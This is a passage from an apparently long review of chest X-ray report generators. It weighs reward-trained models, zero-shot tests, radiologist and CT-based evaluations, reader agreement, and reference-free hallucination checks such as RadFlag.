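
The worked example shows why the second stage is useful. Candidate A scores higher on SembScore and candidate B scores higher on RadGraph F1, which leaves A ahead by 0.09 before BERTScore is counted. If B's BERTScore is more than about 0.25 higher than A's, as it could well be for a near copy of the reference, the first-stage reward is higher for B, even though B denies the effusion. The second stage's error term gives A another 0.25, which is enough to put it safely ahead.

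The error term has much less effect for complicated patients. Removing the only error from a report adds 0.25 to the reward, but cutting four errors to three adds just 0.025. When every draft for a very sick patient contains several errors, the three similarity scores largely determine which draft the training favours.

Liu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning in versions that used only MIMIC-CXR:

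| Training | SembScore | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Imitation | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

The combination is clearly the best, though it also had two more passes through the data than either method alone. In other tests, removing the closeness penalty from the full method lowered 1/RadCliQ by 2.4%. Also merging the two stages lowered it by 4.9%, and using a single score as the reward lowered it by 11.4%. A version that used a language model's overall judgement as the reward reached 0.77, against 1.23 for UniRG-CXR. This comparison is rather unfair, since UniRG-CXR was trained on the components of RadCliQ and the other version was not.

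All these ablations use MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital whose data was used in training. They show that reinforcement learning improves the score there, but not whether it also helps at unseen hospitals. The zero-shot tests don't show this either, because they compare UniRG-CXR only with other developers' models, not with a version of itself trained only by imitation.

### The zero-shot tests

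For these tests, Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU X-ray. They tested it on the usual 590 Indiana studies and on 11,815 proprietary studies from inpatient and outpatient facilities across the United States, none of which overlapped with the training data.

| Model | 1/RadCliQ, IU X-ray | 1/RadCliQ, proprietary | SembScore, IU X-ray | SembScore, proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
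| MedGemma | 1.48 | 0.92 | 0.612 | 0.455 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.614 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.541 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.76 | 0.551 | 0.419 |

The proprietary result is more convincing than the IU X-ray one because the sample is large and the data are private, so the base model is unlikely to have been trained on them. UniRG-CXR's lead over MedGemma in RadCliQ is similar on both datasets, at 0.18 on IU X-ray and 0.19 on the proprietary data. Inverting the score makes the IU X-ray lead look much bigger. But the proprietary studies are American, and the training data already covered dozens of American sites, so the test doesn't indicate how UniRG-CXR would do in Spain or China.

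### Is it "true generalization"?

Liu and colleagues conclude that UniRG-CXR captures clinical meaning instead of memorising templates, "achieving true generalization across data sources, institutions, and domains." The main problem is that they judge it chiefly by 1/RadCliQ, although its training rewarded all three scores that carry weight in RadCliQ. The second training stage also rewarded low CheXprompt error counts, which weakens the CheXprompt comparison in the same way. CheXprompt counted four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports, against 32.3% of MedVersa's and 43.5% of MedGemma's.

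The reward did not include radiologists' judgements. Two radiologists from the United States, one from Canada and one from India rated reports by four models on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted the errors. They could see the current and previous X-rays, so the last two columns count reported findings that the image contradicts and findings that the report leaves out.

| Model | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | All errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
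|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR came first again, but its lead over GPT-5 was only 0.15 points in the overall rating and 0.09 errors per report. On the proprietary data, its 1/RadCliQ had been 56% higher than GPT-5's. The radiologists also rated GPT-5 above MedGemma and MedVersa, although it had scored well below them in both zero-shot tests. The patients were different, so the two sets of results needn't match exactly, but GPT-5's RadCliQ score is probably low in large part because its reports aren't written like the reference reports.

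The overall figures also obscure UniRG-CXR's main strength, which was avoiding false findings. It had about 40% fewer significant ones than GPT-5 and a clearly higher rating for factual accuracy. The rates for significant errors are all consistent with 120 ratings per model, perhaps from four radiologists reading the same 30 studies. With 120 ratings, UniRG-CXR would have had 35 significant false findings and GPT-5 would have had 59, a difference that is probably not due to chance. The counts for omissions would be 105 and 117, which could easily differ by chance. The radiologists agreed only moderately with each other, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings.

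Omissions were three times as common as false findings in UniRG-CXR's reports. For one man of about 90, the model wrote only "Small right pleural effusion" and "Right lung opacity". A radiologist listed six significant omissions, including a left effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube. The numbered two-line format resembles a Stanford impression, so the model may have learned to be this brief from its training reports.

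The studies came from Stanford's CheXpert Plus, one of UniRG-CXR's training sources, although the test patients were new. The radiologists' ratings are therefore evidence that UniRG-CXR generates good reports, but not that it would do so at an unseen hospital. GPT-5 had a harder task because it had not been tuned to Stanford's reports.

Liu and colleagues respond to the worry about the reward by pointing out that UniRG-CXR also improved on RaTEScore, which its training did not reward. This makes it less likely that the model only exploited quirks of the three rewarded scores. But RaTEScore overlaps with RadGraph F1, since both compare clinical terms with the reference report. The RaTEScore result also comes from ReXrank, and the model had trained on data from every source in that test.

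The claim that UniRG-CXR works equally well for all patients needs similar caution. Comparisons by sex, age and race found no significant differences, but the CheXpert Plus test set has only 200 studies. Reports on white women had a 1/RadCliQ of 1.13, compared with 0.92 for reports on non-white women. Because the test could not distinguish a gap of that size from chance, its result doesn't show that the groups get equally good reports.

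### Random DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Normally people or another model choose between them. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, skipped that step. They took the patient's own report as the preferred text and a random other patient's report as the rejected one. For an X-ray $x$ with its own report $y^{+}$ and another patient's report $y^{-}$, the loss is

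$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right report becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. Stock sentences tend to appear in both, so the model gains little by learning them, and the method should push it towards what is particular to the patient.

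The team applied the method to five finished generators. The table gives 1/RadCliQ before and after.

| Model | Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | MIMIC-CXR | 0.779 → 0.799 | 0.626 → 0.673 | 1.074 → 1.070 |
| Stanford | MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus | 0.807 → 0.820 | 0.746 → 0.790 | 1.201 → 1.164 |
| Stanford | CheXpert Plus | 0.681 → 0.685 | 0.711 → 0.720 | 0.894 → 0.926 |
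| CvT2DistilGPT2 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.736 → 0.746 | 0.569 → 0.598 | 1.077 → 1.171 |
| MAIRA-2 | Public and private data | 0.909 → 0.932 | 0.674 → 0.707 | 1.255 → 1.231 |

All five models improved on the two larger datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, but three got worse on IU X-ray, which comes from Indiana. Those losses were at most about 3%, and CvT2DistilGPT2 gained almost 9% on IU X-ray, so the effect there is best described as unpredictable. The method seems to have helped at one unseen hospital, since the two models trained only on Boston data improved by 5% and 7.5% on CheXpert Plus, which comes from Stanford.

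Samokhin and colleagues blame the losses on Indiana's different style. The losses could also arise because the method makes models describe more abnormalities, which suits Boston's sicker patients better than Indiana's. In one of the team's examples, the original model's report on a Boston patient mentions a new stomach tube and describes the other devices and the lungs as unchanged. The report after Random DPO adds a small left effusion and contradicts itself about the right one, describing it first as large and then as "a small to moderate right pleural effusion". A radiologist who reviewed 100 Boston cases nevertheless preferred the new reports in 33 and the old ones in seven, with the rest tied. The model in that review was one of the three whose score fell in Indiana.

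### More hospitals or more data?

The scores before Random DPO in the same table are some of the best evidence on training with data from more than one hospital, because the three Stanford models share a design. The model trained on both hospitals' data scored 1.201 on IU X-ray, compared with 1.074 for the model trained only on Boston data and 0.894 for the one trained only on Stanford data. It also beat the single-hospital models at the hospitals they were trained on.

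The improvement in Indiana seems to be mainly in wording and detail. Adding Stanford reports to the Boston training data raised BERTScore from 0.433 to 0.466 and RadGraph F1 from 0.173 to 0.212, but SembScore, which measures agreement on 14 disease labels, fell slightly from 0.592 to 0.587. Adding Stanford also nearly doubled the training data, so more Boston reports might have produced some of the same gain. A fair test would keep the number of reports fixed and vary only the number of hospitals.

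Musinguzi and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can score well in Indiana without training on data from many hospitals. They started from the same base model as UniRG-CXR but trained it only on MIMIC-CXR. Their model's RadGraph F1 was 36.5 out of 100 on IU X-ray, against about 36 for UniRG-CXR, and 27.9 against 26.7 on MIMIC-CXR. However, they rebuilt UniRG-CXR from its published description, and their version may be weaker than Microsoft's. RadGraph F1 was also part of the reward used to train their own model, and the test included no label scores or error counts.

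Adding hospitals with different disease rates could even make a generator worse, because it could learn the same shortcut as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers, which used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict disease. The site rankings in the ReXrank Challenge don't show whether adding hospitals helps either.

### General-purpose models

Early general-purpose models did not write accurate reports, even though in principle they had no single hospital's style to unlearn. *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and an earlier version of GPT-4 on 800 studies from Boston, Indiana and Stanford. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.134 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.059 on IU X-ray. Adding examples, step-by-step instructions and the patient's indication helped somewhat, but the best result on MIMIC-CXR was 0.273, compared with 0.473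 for the best specialised model.

To find the cause, the team grouped the X-rays by their true condition and looked at the labels the model predicted for each group. The mix of labels was much the same in every group, so the model was hardly using the image. It was also weak at writing. Even when the team supplied the correct conditions, its reports were less accurate and less natural than those of a small language model tuned on radiology reports.

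Going by the four radiologists' ratings, GPT-5 is much better, but it still had many more significant false findings than UniRG-CXR. In Liu and colleagues' test on MIMIC-CXR, it made little use of a patient's history. For patients with one earlier X-ray, it scored 0.90 on 1/RadCliQ, compared with 0.81 for copying the previous report. UniRG-CXR scored 1.36, but unlike GPT-5, it had been trained on that hospital's reports.

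The newest comparison, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (July 2026), comes from a company that sells radiology software and covers three general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One test simulates a British radiology exam with 25 abnormal X-rays of various body parts, for which the average pass mark was 73.2 out of 125. The other has 12,103 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, most of them based on ReXGradient.

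| Model | Restriction | Mean exam score, out of 125 | Chest questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 300 tokens | 63.5 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512 tokens, reasoning switched off | 44.6 | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 512 tokens, medium reasoning | 36.9 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 tokens | 23.6 | 59.5% |

GPT-5.4 nearly matched the specialised model on the chest questions, even without reasoning. The gap was much wider on the exam, which required free-text answers. But these settings could easily have lowered the general models' scores, especially the 100-token limit, which is too short to fully describe a complicated X-ray. The company also built the exam and used a language model to mark it.

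None of the three general models has a score for writing full reports on ReXGradient, the multi-site task closest to this section's question. The versions tested also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In a fair test, current general models would be allowed to reason and have enough output length for a whole report. Radiologists would then compare the reports with the X-rays, because the models' style seems to worsen their RadCliQ scores.

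## What do radiologists find when they check reports from an unseen hospital?

A radiologist who looks at the X-ray can judge a generated report without comparing it with the hospital's own. Writing style then matters less, and mistakes in the original report don't count against the generator. In the most detailed study of this kind, from an emergency department in Seoul, four openly available generators mostly did worse than the hospital's radiologists. A commercial generator, AIRead, did better than the radiologists, but it may have been trained on very similar data, and the comparison put the radiologists at a disadvantage.

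### The Seoul study

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five generators on X-rays of 478 adults who came to Seoul National University Hospital's emergency department between January 2022 and April 2025. All had fever, chills or respiratory symptoms, and a CT scan on the same day. CT shows far more than a single X-ray, so it can reveal findings that a report left out.

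AIRead comes from the Korean company Soombit.ai. The other four were MAIRA-2, MedVersa, Google's MedGemma and Alibaba's Lingshu, whose parameters anyone can download. The team ran all five without further training. Each generator received one frontal X-ray, with no patient history or earlier images.

Three thoracic radiologists then rated six reports for each patient: the five generated ones and the one the hospital's own radiologist wrote at the time. They could see the X-ray but did not know who or what had written each report. Each source of reports received 1,434 ratings.

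One of their scales was RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology created so that radiologists could check each other's work. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means the report contains an understandable miss, and 3 means the miss is unacceptable. The letter "a" marks a miss that is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" marks one that is likely to. Missing a faint nodule behind a rib might get 2b, while missing a large pneumothorax would get 3b.

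The acceptability scale measures how much work a report needs before a radiologist could sign it:

- 4: acceptable as it stands
- 3: acceptable after quick edits, for example to add how severe a finding is
- 2: acceptable only after major revision, because the report omits a finding or could mislead
- 1: not acceptable even after editing, because of major errors such as a missed disease or the wrong side

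The readers also recorded "hallucinations", by which Lim and colleagues mean unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray or a measurement in centimetres. An invented pneumothorax doesn't count as a hallucination here, though it can worsen the other two scores.

| Source | Median length, words | RADPEER 3b | RADPEER 2b or 3b | Acceptable with minor or no revision | Acceptable as is | Unsupported statement |
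|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% |

The six sources differ almost entirely in their rates of unacceptable misses (3b), which were higher for the open generators. Understandable misses (2b) made up between 11% and 16% of ratings for every source, including the radiologists, calculated by subtracting the 3b rate from the combined rate.

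MedGemma came closest to the radiologists, with a 3b rate only three points higher and a similar share of reports acceptable as they stood. Its reports were very long, however, and they often listed many possibilities. For a 26-year-old man whose lung had partly collapsed because of a large pneumothorax, MedGemma described the collapsed tissue as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. A scale built around misses is lenient towards a report that mentions nearly everything. (The radiologists who evaluated UniRG-CXR on Stanford X-rays rated MedVersa above MedGemma, the reverse of the order in Seoul.)

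Unsupported statements were common in reports from all four open generators. MAIRA-2 compared a patient's X-ray with an earlier one that it had never received, and MedVersa's report on the man with the large pneumothorax mentioned a conversation with his doctor. Both kinds of statement probably come from the reports the models were trained on. The radiologists' rate of 0.1% is low partly because Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained comparisons, and left three more out of this count because their reports contained measurements. The generators' comparisons were still unsupported, because the generators were given no earlier X-rays.

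The open generators might have done better under other conditions. MAIRA-2 can use a lateral view, an earlier study and the reason for the examination, but it had none of these here. The MedGemma version was small, with 4 billion parameters. Lim and colleagues prompted it only with "Describe this X-ray", and that prompt may explain the length of its answers.

### Omissions that CT reveals

Three other readings of the same X-ray can all miss the same abnormality, so the team also compared the reports with CT. One of three thoracic radiologists reviewed each CT scan for 15 abnormalities, and a labelling program extracted the findings from the X-ray reports. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with a finding on CT whose X-ray report mentions it. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding on CT whose X-ray report doesn't claim it. The table gives sensitivity first.

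| Source | Lung opacity (257 patients) | Pleural effusion (202) | Nodule or mass (112) | Pneumothorax (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's radiologists | 60.7% / 85.1% | 43.1% / 97.5% | 20.5% / 97.0% | 7 of 9 / 99.8% |
| AIRead | 77.8% / 70.6% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 36.6% / 87.4% | 7 of 9 / 100% |
| MedGemma | 76.7% / 47.5% | 71.8% / 75.0% | 26.8% / 82.8% | 2 of 9 / 98.1% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% / 82.8% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 7.1% / 98.1% | 5 of 9 / 99.6% |
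| MedVersa | 39.3% / 86.9% | 48.0% / 97.1% | 3.6% / 98.4% | 4 of 9 / 99.4% |
| Lingshu | 16.3% / 89.1% | 21.3% / 90.2% | 0.9% / 99.5% | 0 of 9 / 99.6% |

Lung opacity here means consolidation or a fainter haze, either of which can be a sign of pneumonia. MAIRA-2 left it out for about half of the patients who had it, MedVersa for 61% and Lingshu for 84%. Lingshu's specificity was 89%, but only because it rarely reported an opacity at all. It reported one for 16% of the patients who had one and 11% of those who didn't, so its reports depended little on whether an opacity was there. MedGemma, by contrast, reported an opacity in more than half of the patients without one. Some of these false reports could come from the labelling program, if it counted each possibility on MedGemma's lists as a finding.

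The hospital's radiologists also missed many findings, leaving out 101 of the 257 opacities, 115 of the 202 effusions and 89 of the 112 nodules or masses. Many of these were probably invisible on the X-ray. In one woman with fever, every reader judged the X-ray normal, but CT showed a subtle haze in both lungs that suggested pneumonia. No source reported the miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs) that CT found in 10 patients. MedGemma reported fluid around the heart in three of the 59 patients who had it and in eight who didn't. The other sources never reported it.

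But the limits of X-rays can't explain all the omissions, because every source had the same images. AIRead reported 138 effusions that CT confirmed and the radiologists reported 87, so in at least 51 patients AIRead reported an effusion that the radiologists did not. A few of these could be lucky guesses, but at AIRead's false-alarm rate of 8%, guessing would account for at most about 16 of its correct reports.

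A radiologist may also notice a finding and leave it out of the report. CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 patients. The radiologists mentioned it in 16 of them, and the generators in 52 to 65. An enlarged heart is fairly easy to see, so radiologists who wrote five words about a feverish patient probably often left it out because it wasn't urgent. The CT comparison therefore measures what the next doctor will read in the report, rather than what the radiologist noticed.

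### Did AIRead outperform the radiologists?

Lim and colleagues conclude that AIRead outperformed the radiologists in diagnostic quality. The readers' ratings clearly support this, but the counts behind the CT percentages show more mixed results.

| Finding | Correct reports, radiologists → AIRead | False reports, radiologists → AIRead |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 156 → 200 | 33 → 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 87 → 138 | 7 → 22 |
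| Nodule or mass | 23 → 41 | 11 → 46 |
| Pneumothorax | 7 → 7 | 1 → 0 |

For effusions, AIRead made 51 more correct reports and 15 more false ones, which is a real improvement. For opacities, it made 44 more correct reports and 32 more false ones, but radiologists could also raise both numbers by reporting more of the doubtful cases. For nodules, it added more false reports than correct ones, and each false nodule might lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

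The readers would have missed many of these false opacities in their ratings. They scored the reports using the X-ray, before the team reviewed the CT scans, so they had no way to mark down a false opacity that the X-ray seemed to show. This helps explain why AIRead reported an opacity in 65 patients without one but received a 3b in only 5.3% of ratings.

The study may also not have treated all the sources equally. One of its five authors works for Soombit.ai. The three readers are also authors, and hiding a report's source from them works poorly when one report has 10 words and another has 275. Lim and colleagues note that Korean radiologists usually write concisely, which may have made the readers favour concise reports. AIRead's reports were the shortest of the generated ones.

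Seoul National University Hospital may not have been unseen for AIRead. Soombit.ai trained AIRead on about 14 million X-rays and reports from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. Lim and colleagues don't name the 11 hospitals, so the Seoul hospital could be one of them. Even if it isn't, AIRead was trained on data from other large Korean hospitals. MedVersa learned chest X-ray reporting mainly from about 122,000 Boston X-rays, and MAIRA-2 from 510,000 image-report pairs. None of this data is known to be Korean. AIRead's lead could come from more familiar training data, many times more of it, or a better design, and this study doesn't show which. But it does show how the four open generators perform at a hospital that was almost certainly new to them.

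The strike by young doctors across South Korea in February 2024 isn't the main explanation for AIRead's lead over the radiologists. Before the strike, most of the reports came from residents, who are still training as radiologists. After it began, fully qualified radiologists had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. AIRead did better than both groups. Residents' reports on 358 patients had a 3b rate of 13.3%, compared with 5.6% for AIRead on the same patients. For the 120 patients whose reports came from qualified radiologists, the rates were 15.8% and 4.4%. The radiologists may still have been an unusually weak comparison, because the study never compares AIRead with qualified radiologists on a normal workload.

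The comparison may have been biased in the radiologists' favor, because some of them may have seen the CT scan before finishing their reports. No generator had access to the scan.

AIRead's lead over the radiologists also depends on the patients' age. Among patients under 65, 84.0% of AIRead's reports and 79.9% of the radiologists' were acceptable with minor or no revision. Among those aged 65 and over, AIRead's rate was about the same (85.0%), but the radiologists' was lower (69.7%). Older patients tend to have more findings, and a five-word report has little room for them. AIRead's lead might be much smaller in a department with younger patients.

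### Earlier tests of the same company's model

AI compared less favourably with radiologists in two earlier studies. Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published the later one in *Radiology* in September 2025. They had seven thoracic radiologists rate reports from KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model, and from radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the readers accepted 88.4% of the AI's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' with minor or no revision. They accepted 66.8% of the AI's reports without any revision, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists'.

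ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health checkups and a public dataset of outpatients. The comparison with radiologists excluded only the intensive care patients, who are often the hardest to report on.

The AI was again more sensitive and less specific than the radiologists. It identified 81.2% of the X-rays with an abnormality that needed attention, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists, but its specificity was 81.0%, compared with their 93.6%. Most radiologists surveyed for the study thought the reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a position statement for the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts who had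 tried the software and likewise called the accuracy and reliability of AI drafts uncertain.

In the two studies from Seoul, the AI's reports were rated worse than radiologists' in Hwang's study but better in Lim's, because the radiologists' ratings fell more than the AI's did. The share of the AI's reports that were acceptable without changes fell from 66.8% in Hwang's study to 58.2% in Lim's, while the radiologists' share fell from 75.7% to 43.5%. Lim's patients all had symptoms and a CT scan, so they were probably harder to report on than people at health checkups.

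Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, tested what Lim and colleagues describe as an early version of AIRead. Its developers had trained it on 8.8 million X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. KARA-CXR was trained on the same amount of data from the same number of institutions, so the two are probably the same model or closely related. The three studies therefore test one company's technology and provide little evidence about whether other developers could get similar results.

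Four radiologists each judged the reports on 2,145 X-rays and said whether they would sign them without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of those written by radiologists and 29.6% of GPT-4V's. They ranked the model's report first most often.

The model tested by Hong and colleagues found 181 of 190 cases of pneumothorax, or 95.3%. This result is hard to compare with AIRead's 7 of 9 in the emergency department, because AIRead was checked against CT, while Hong and colleagues used radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, which exclude any pneumothorax too small to see on an X-ray. With only nine cases, AIRead's true rate could also be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

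Only some of the hospitals in this test were unseen. Some X-rays came from public collections in Boston, Indiana, Spain and Vietnam, which were presumably new to the model. The developers had held the other X-rays out of training, but these apparently came from the training hospitals. The published rates combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the reports were worse at the new hospitals.

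### Two smaller tests

The generator CXR-LLaVA had a clearer test. Its developers trained it on public collections that did not include IU X-ray, and they built its image encoder from scratch, so Indiana was new to it as far as the images go. Three radiologists rated its reports on 50 Indiana X-rays, half of them normal, along with the original reports. *CXR-LLaVA* gives these results:

| Rating | CXR-LLaVA | Original reports |
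|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as is | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| Acceptable after minor revision | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Acceptable after major revision | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Unacceptable | 22.0% | 12.0% |

The generator's reports were almost as likely as the originals to need no changes, but nearly twice as likely to be unacceptable. The developers give only an average across normal and abnormal X-rays. If the readers accepted all the generator's reports on normal X-rays with minor or no revision, they accepted only 45% of its reports on abnormal ones. If some of the reports on normal X-rays failed, the rate for abnormal ones would be higher.

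The readers also found 12% of the original reports unacceptable. Reference reports do contain errors, but the readers may have rejected some of these only because they described details from a lateral view that the readers didn't have.

The label results suggest that CXR-LLaVA detected a smaller share of findings in Indiana than in Boston. Its sensitivity fell from 85% to 71% for pleural effusion and from 35% to 7% for pneumothorax. Milder disease in Indiana could explain some of the drop. These figures overstate the model's sensitivity, because the developers excluded cases in which the labelling program found no mention of a finding. Leaving an effusion out of a report would apparently not have lowered the measured sensitivity.

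The other small test has the best-looking result but weaker evidence. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CPVB-RG* that radiologists judged 89.6% of their small generator's reports on 135 clinical cases "overall correct". The generator compares the current X-ray with an earlier one. Of the reports judged overall correct, 82 were completely correct and 39 had only minor omissions. Another eight mixed correct statements with errors or important omissions, and six were completely wrong.

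The team chose the cases to cover 14 types of finding, so most were presumably abnormal. That makes 89.6% surprisingly high. In the ReXrank Challenge, the best generator avoided significant errors in only 43% of its reports on abnormal studies. On MIMIC-CXR, CPVB-RG had a recall of 0.482 over the 14 CheXbert labels, so it missed about half of the labelled findings. Either the clinical cases were much easier, or the reviewers counted many omissions as minor that others would not. One of the three published examples describes fluid in the lungs but leaves out the enlarged heart in the reference report.

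The review also had no radiologists' reports for comparison. One radiologist assessed each report and two others then checked the assessment, so those two may have been reluctant to overrule a colleague. Xiang and colleagues don't name the hospital in the main paper, but it was probably unseen because they trained the generator on MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray.

| Test | Was the hospital unseen? | Generated reports accepted | Radiologists' reports accepted |
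|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, four open generators | Almost certainly | 41% to 71% | 74% |
| Lim and colleagues, AIRead | Unclear; similar hospitals in training | 85% | 74% |
| Hwang's study, KARA-CXR | Unclear; training hospitals not named in the news reports | 88% | 89% |
| Hong and colleagues, early AIRead | Partly | 71%, without changes | 73%, without changes |
| *CXR-LLaVA* | Yes | 73% | 84% |
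| Xiang and colleagues, CPVB-RG | Probably | 90% "overall correct" | Not rated |

Unless the table notes otherwise, "accepted" includes reports that needed minor revision. In the two tests where the hospital was clearly or almost certainly unseen, all five generators did worse than the radiologists. The generators that matched or beat the radiologists all came from Soombit.ai, which trained them on millions of X-rays, many of them Korean. Large and varied training data may explain their results, but a fair test would need a hospital in a country that none of the data came from.

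### How much the readers disagree

All these percentages depend on readers who often disagree. In the Seoul study, the three readers gave the same verdict on whether a report deserved a 3b in 69% of cases. That overstates how well they agreed, because most reports are not 3b and readers will agree on many of them by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

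Here $P_o$ is the share of reader pairs who agree, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree if the same number of 3b scores were assigned to reports at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lim and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.389 for 3b, with 0.471 for Lingshu's reports, 0.210 for the radiologists' and 0.069 for AIRead's. For AIRead, pairs of readers agreed 90.7% of the time, but they would have agreed 90.0% of the time by chance.

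The readers therefore agreed that AIRead had few unacceptable misses, but they hardly agreed on which reports contained them. The published rates of unanimous verdicts allow a rough estimate of how the 3b scores were spread over the 478 patients.

| Source | Average 3b rate | 3b from at least one reader | 3b from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 14% to 15% | Under 1% |
| Hospital's radiologists | 13.9% | 28% to 33% | 0% to 4% |
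| MedGemma | 16.8% | 33% to 38% | 0% to 6% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36% to 47% | 2% to 13% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38% to 51% | 1% to 13% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 56% to 69% | 17% to 30% |

AIRead's rate of unacceptable misses can be under 1%, about 5% or about 14%, depending on how many readers have to object. The ranking of the sources changes much less. AIRead stays ahead of the radiologists whether the count uses the average rating or any single objection, and Lingshu is always last. Each reader rated all six reports for every patient, so a strict reader lowered the ratings of all the sources. But rates from studies with different readers can't be compared. This is another reason to have radiologists' reports rated alongside the generated ones, which the CPVB-RG review did not do.

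The readers agreed much better on unsupported statements, with an overall kappa of 0.671 and almost 0.8 for MAIRA-2 and MedVersa. Spotting an unsupported comparison takes less judgement than deciding whether a miss is excusable. Agreement was low for MedGemma (0.190), perhaps because it is harder to tell when a long list of possible diagnoses goes beyond what the image can support. All four unsupported statements recorded for AIRead were flagged by only one of the three readers.

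The readers agreed least about whether the language was clear, with a kappa below zero. They rated 69.7% of MedGemma's reports as clear, the lowest share of any source, but agreed unanimously on only 15.3% of them. One reader consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists. The figures are consistent with two readers finding nearly all of its reports clear and the third finding nearly all of them unclear, which would mean that MedGemma ranked last because of one reader's taste.

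## Can errors be caught without a reference report?

When a generator drafts a report for a new patient, no radiologist has written one yet, so a hospital can't calculate CheXbert F1, GREEN or any other score that needs a reference. It needs a check that uses only the X-ray, the draft and the model. Researchers have built several such checks, and these catch some invented findings. But most judge only what the draft states, so they are much worse at catching omissions. Few have been tested on data from a hospital that played no part in building them.

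### Statements that do not recur

Generators choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same X-ray can therefore produce ten somewhat different reports. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, built an early check on the idea that a model repeats what it is sure of and varies what it makes up. RadFlag has three steps:

1. The generator writes a draft at a low temperature and ten more reports at a higher one.
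2. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten reports support each sentence in the draft.
3. RadFlag flags every sentence whose count falls below a cut-off, which was six for the generator MedVersa.

If the draft mentions a small right pneumothorax and only two of the other ten reports do, RadFlag flags that sentence.

The team set RadFlag's cut-off on 300 MIMIC-CXR reports and tested it on 208 others. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if the reference report did not fully support it, so the label covers true findings that the radiologist left out as well as invented ones. RadFlag flagged 201 of the 1,428 sentences in MedVersa's reports, and 147 of those were hallucinated, a precision of 73%. However, it caught only 28% of the 522 hallucinated sentences. Deleting every flagged sentence would lower the hallucinated share from 37% to 31%.

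RadFlag was more useful for deciding which reports to check first. The 57 reports with two or more flagged sentences contained 4.2 hallucinated sentences on average, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. RadFlag did best on sentences about devices and bones. For sentences about the lungs, the heart and the lining of the lungs, it flagged about as many correct ones as hallucinated ones.

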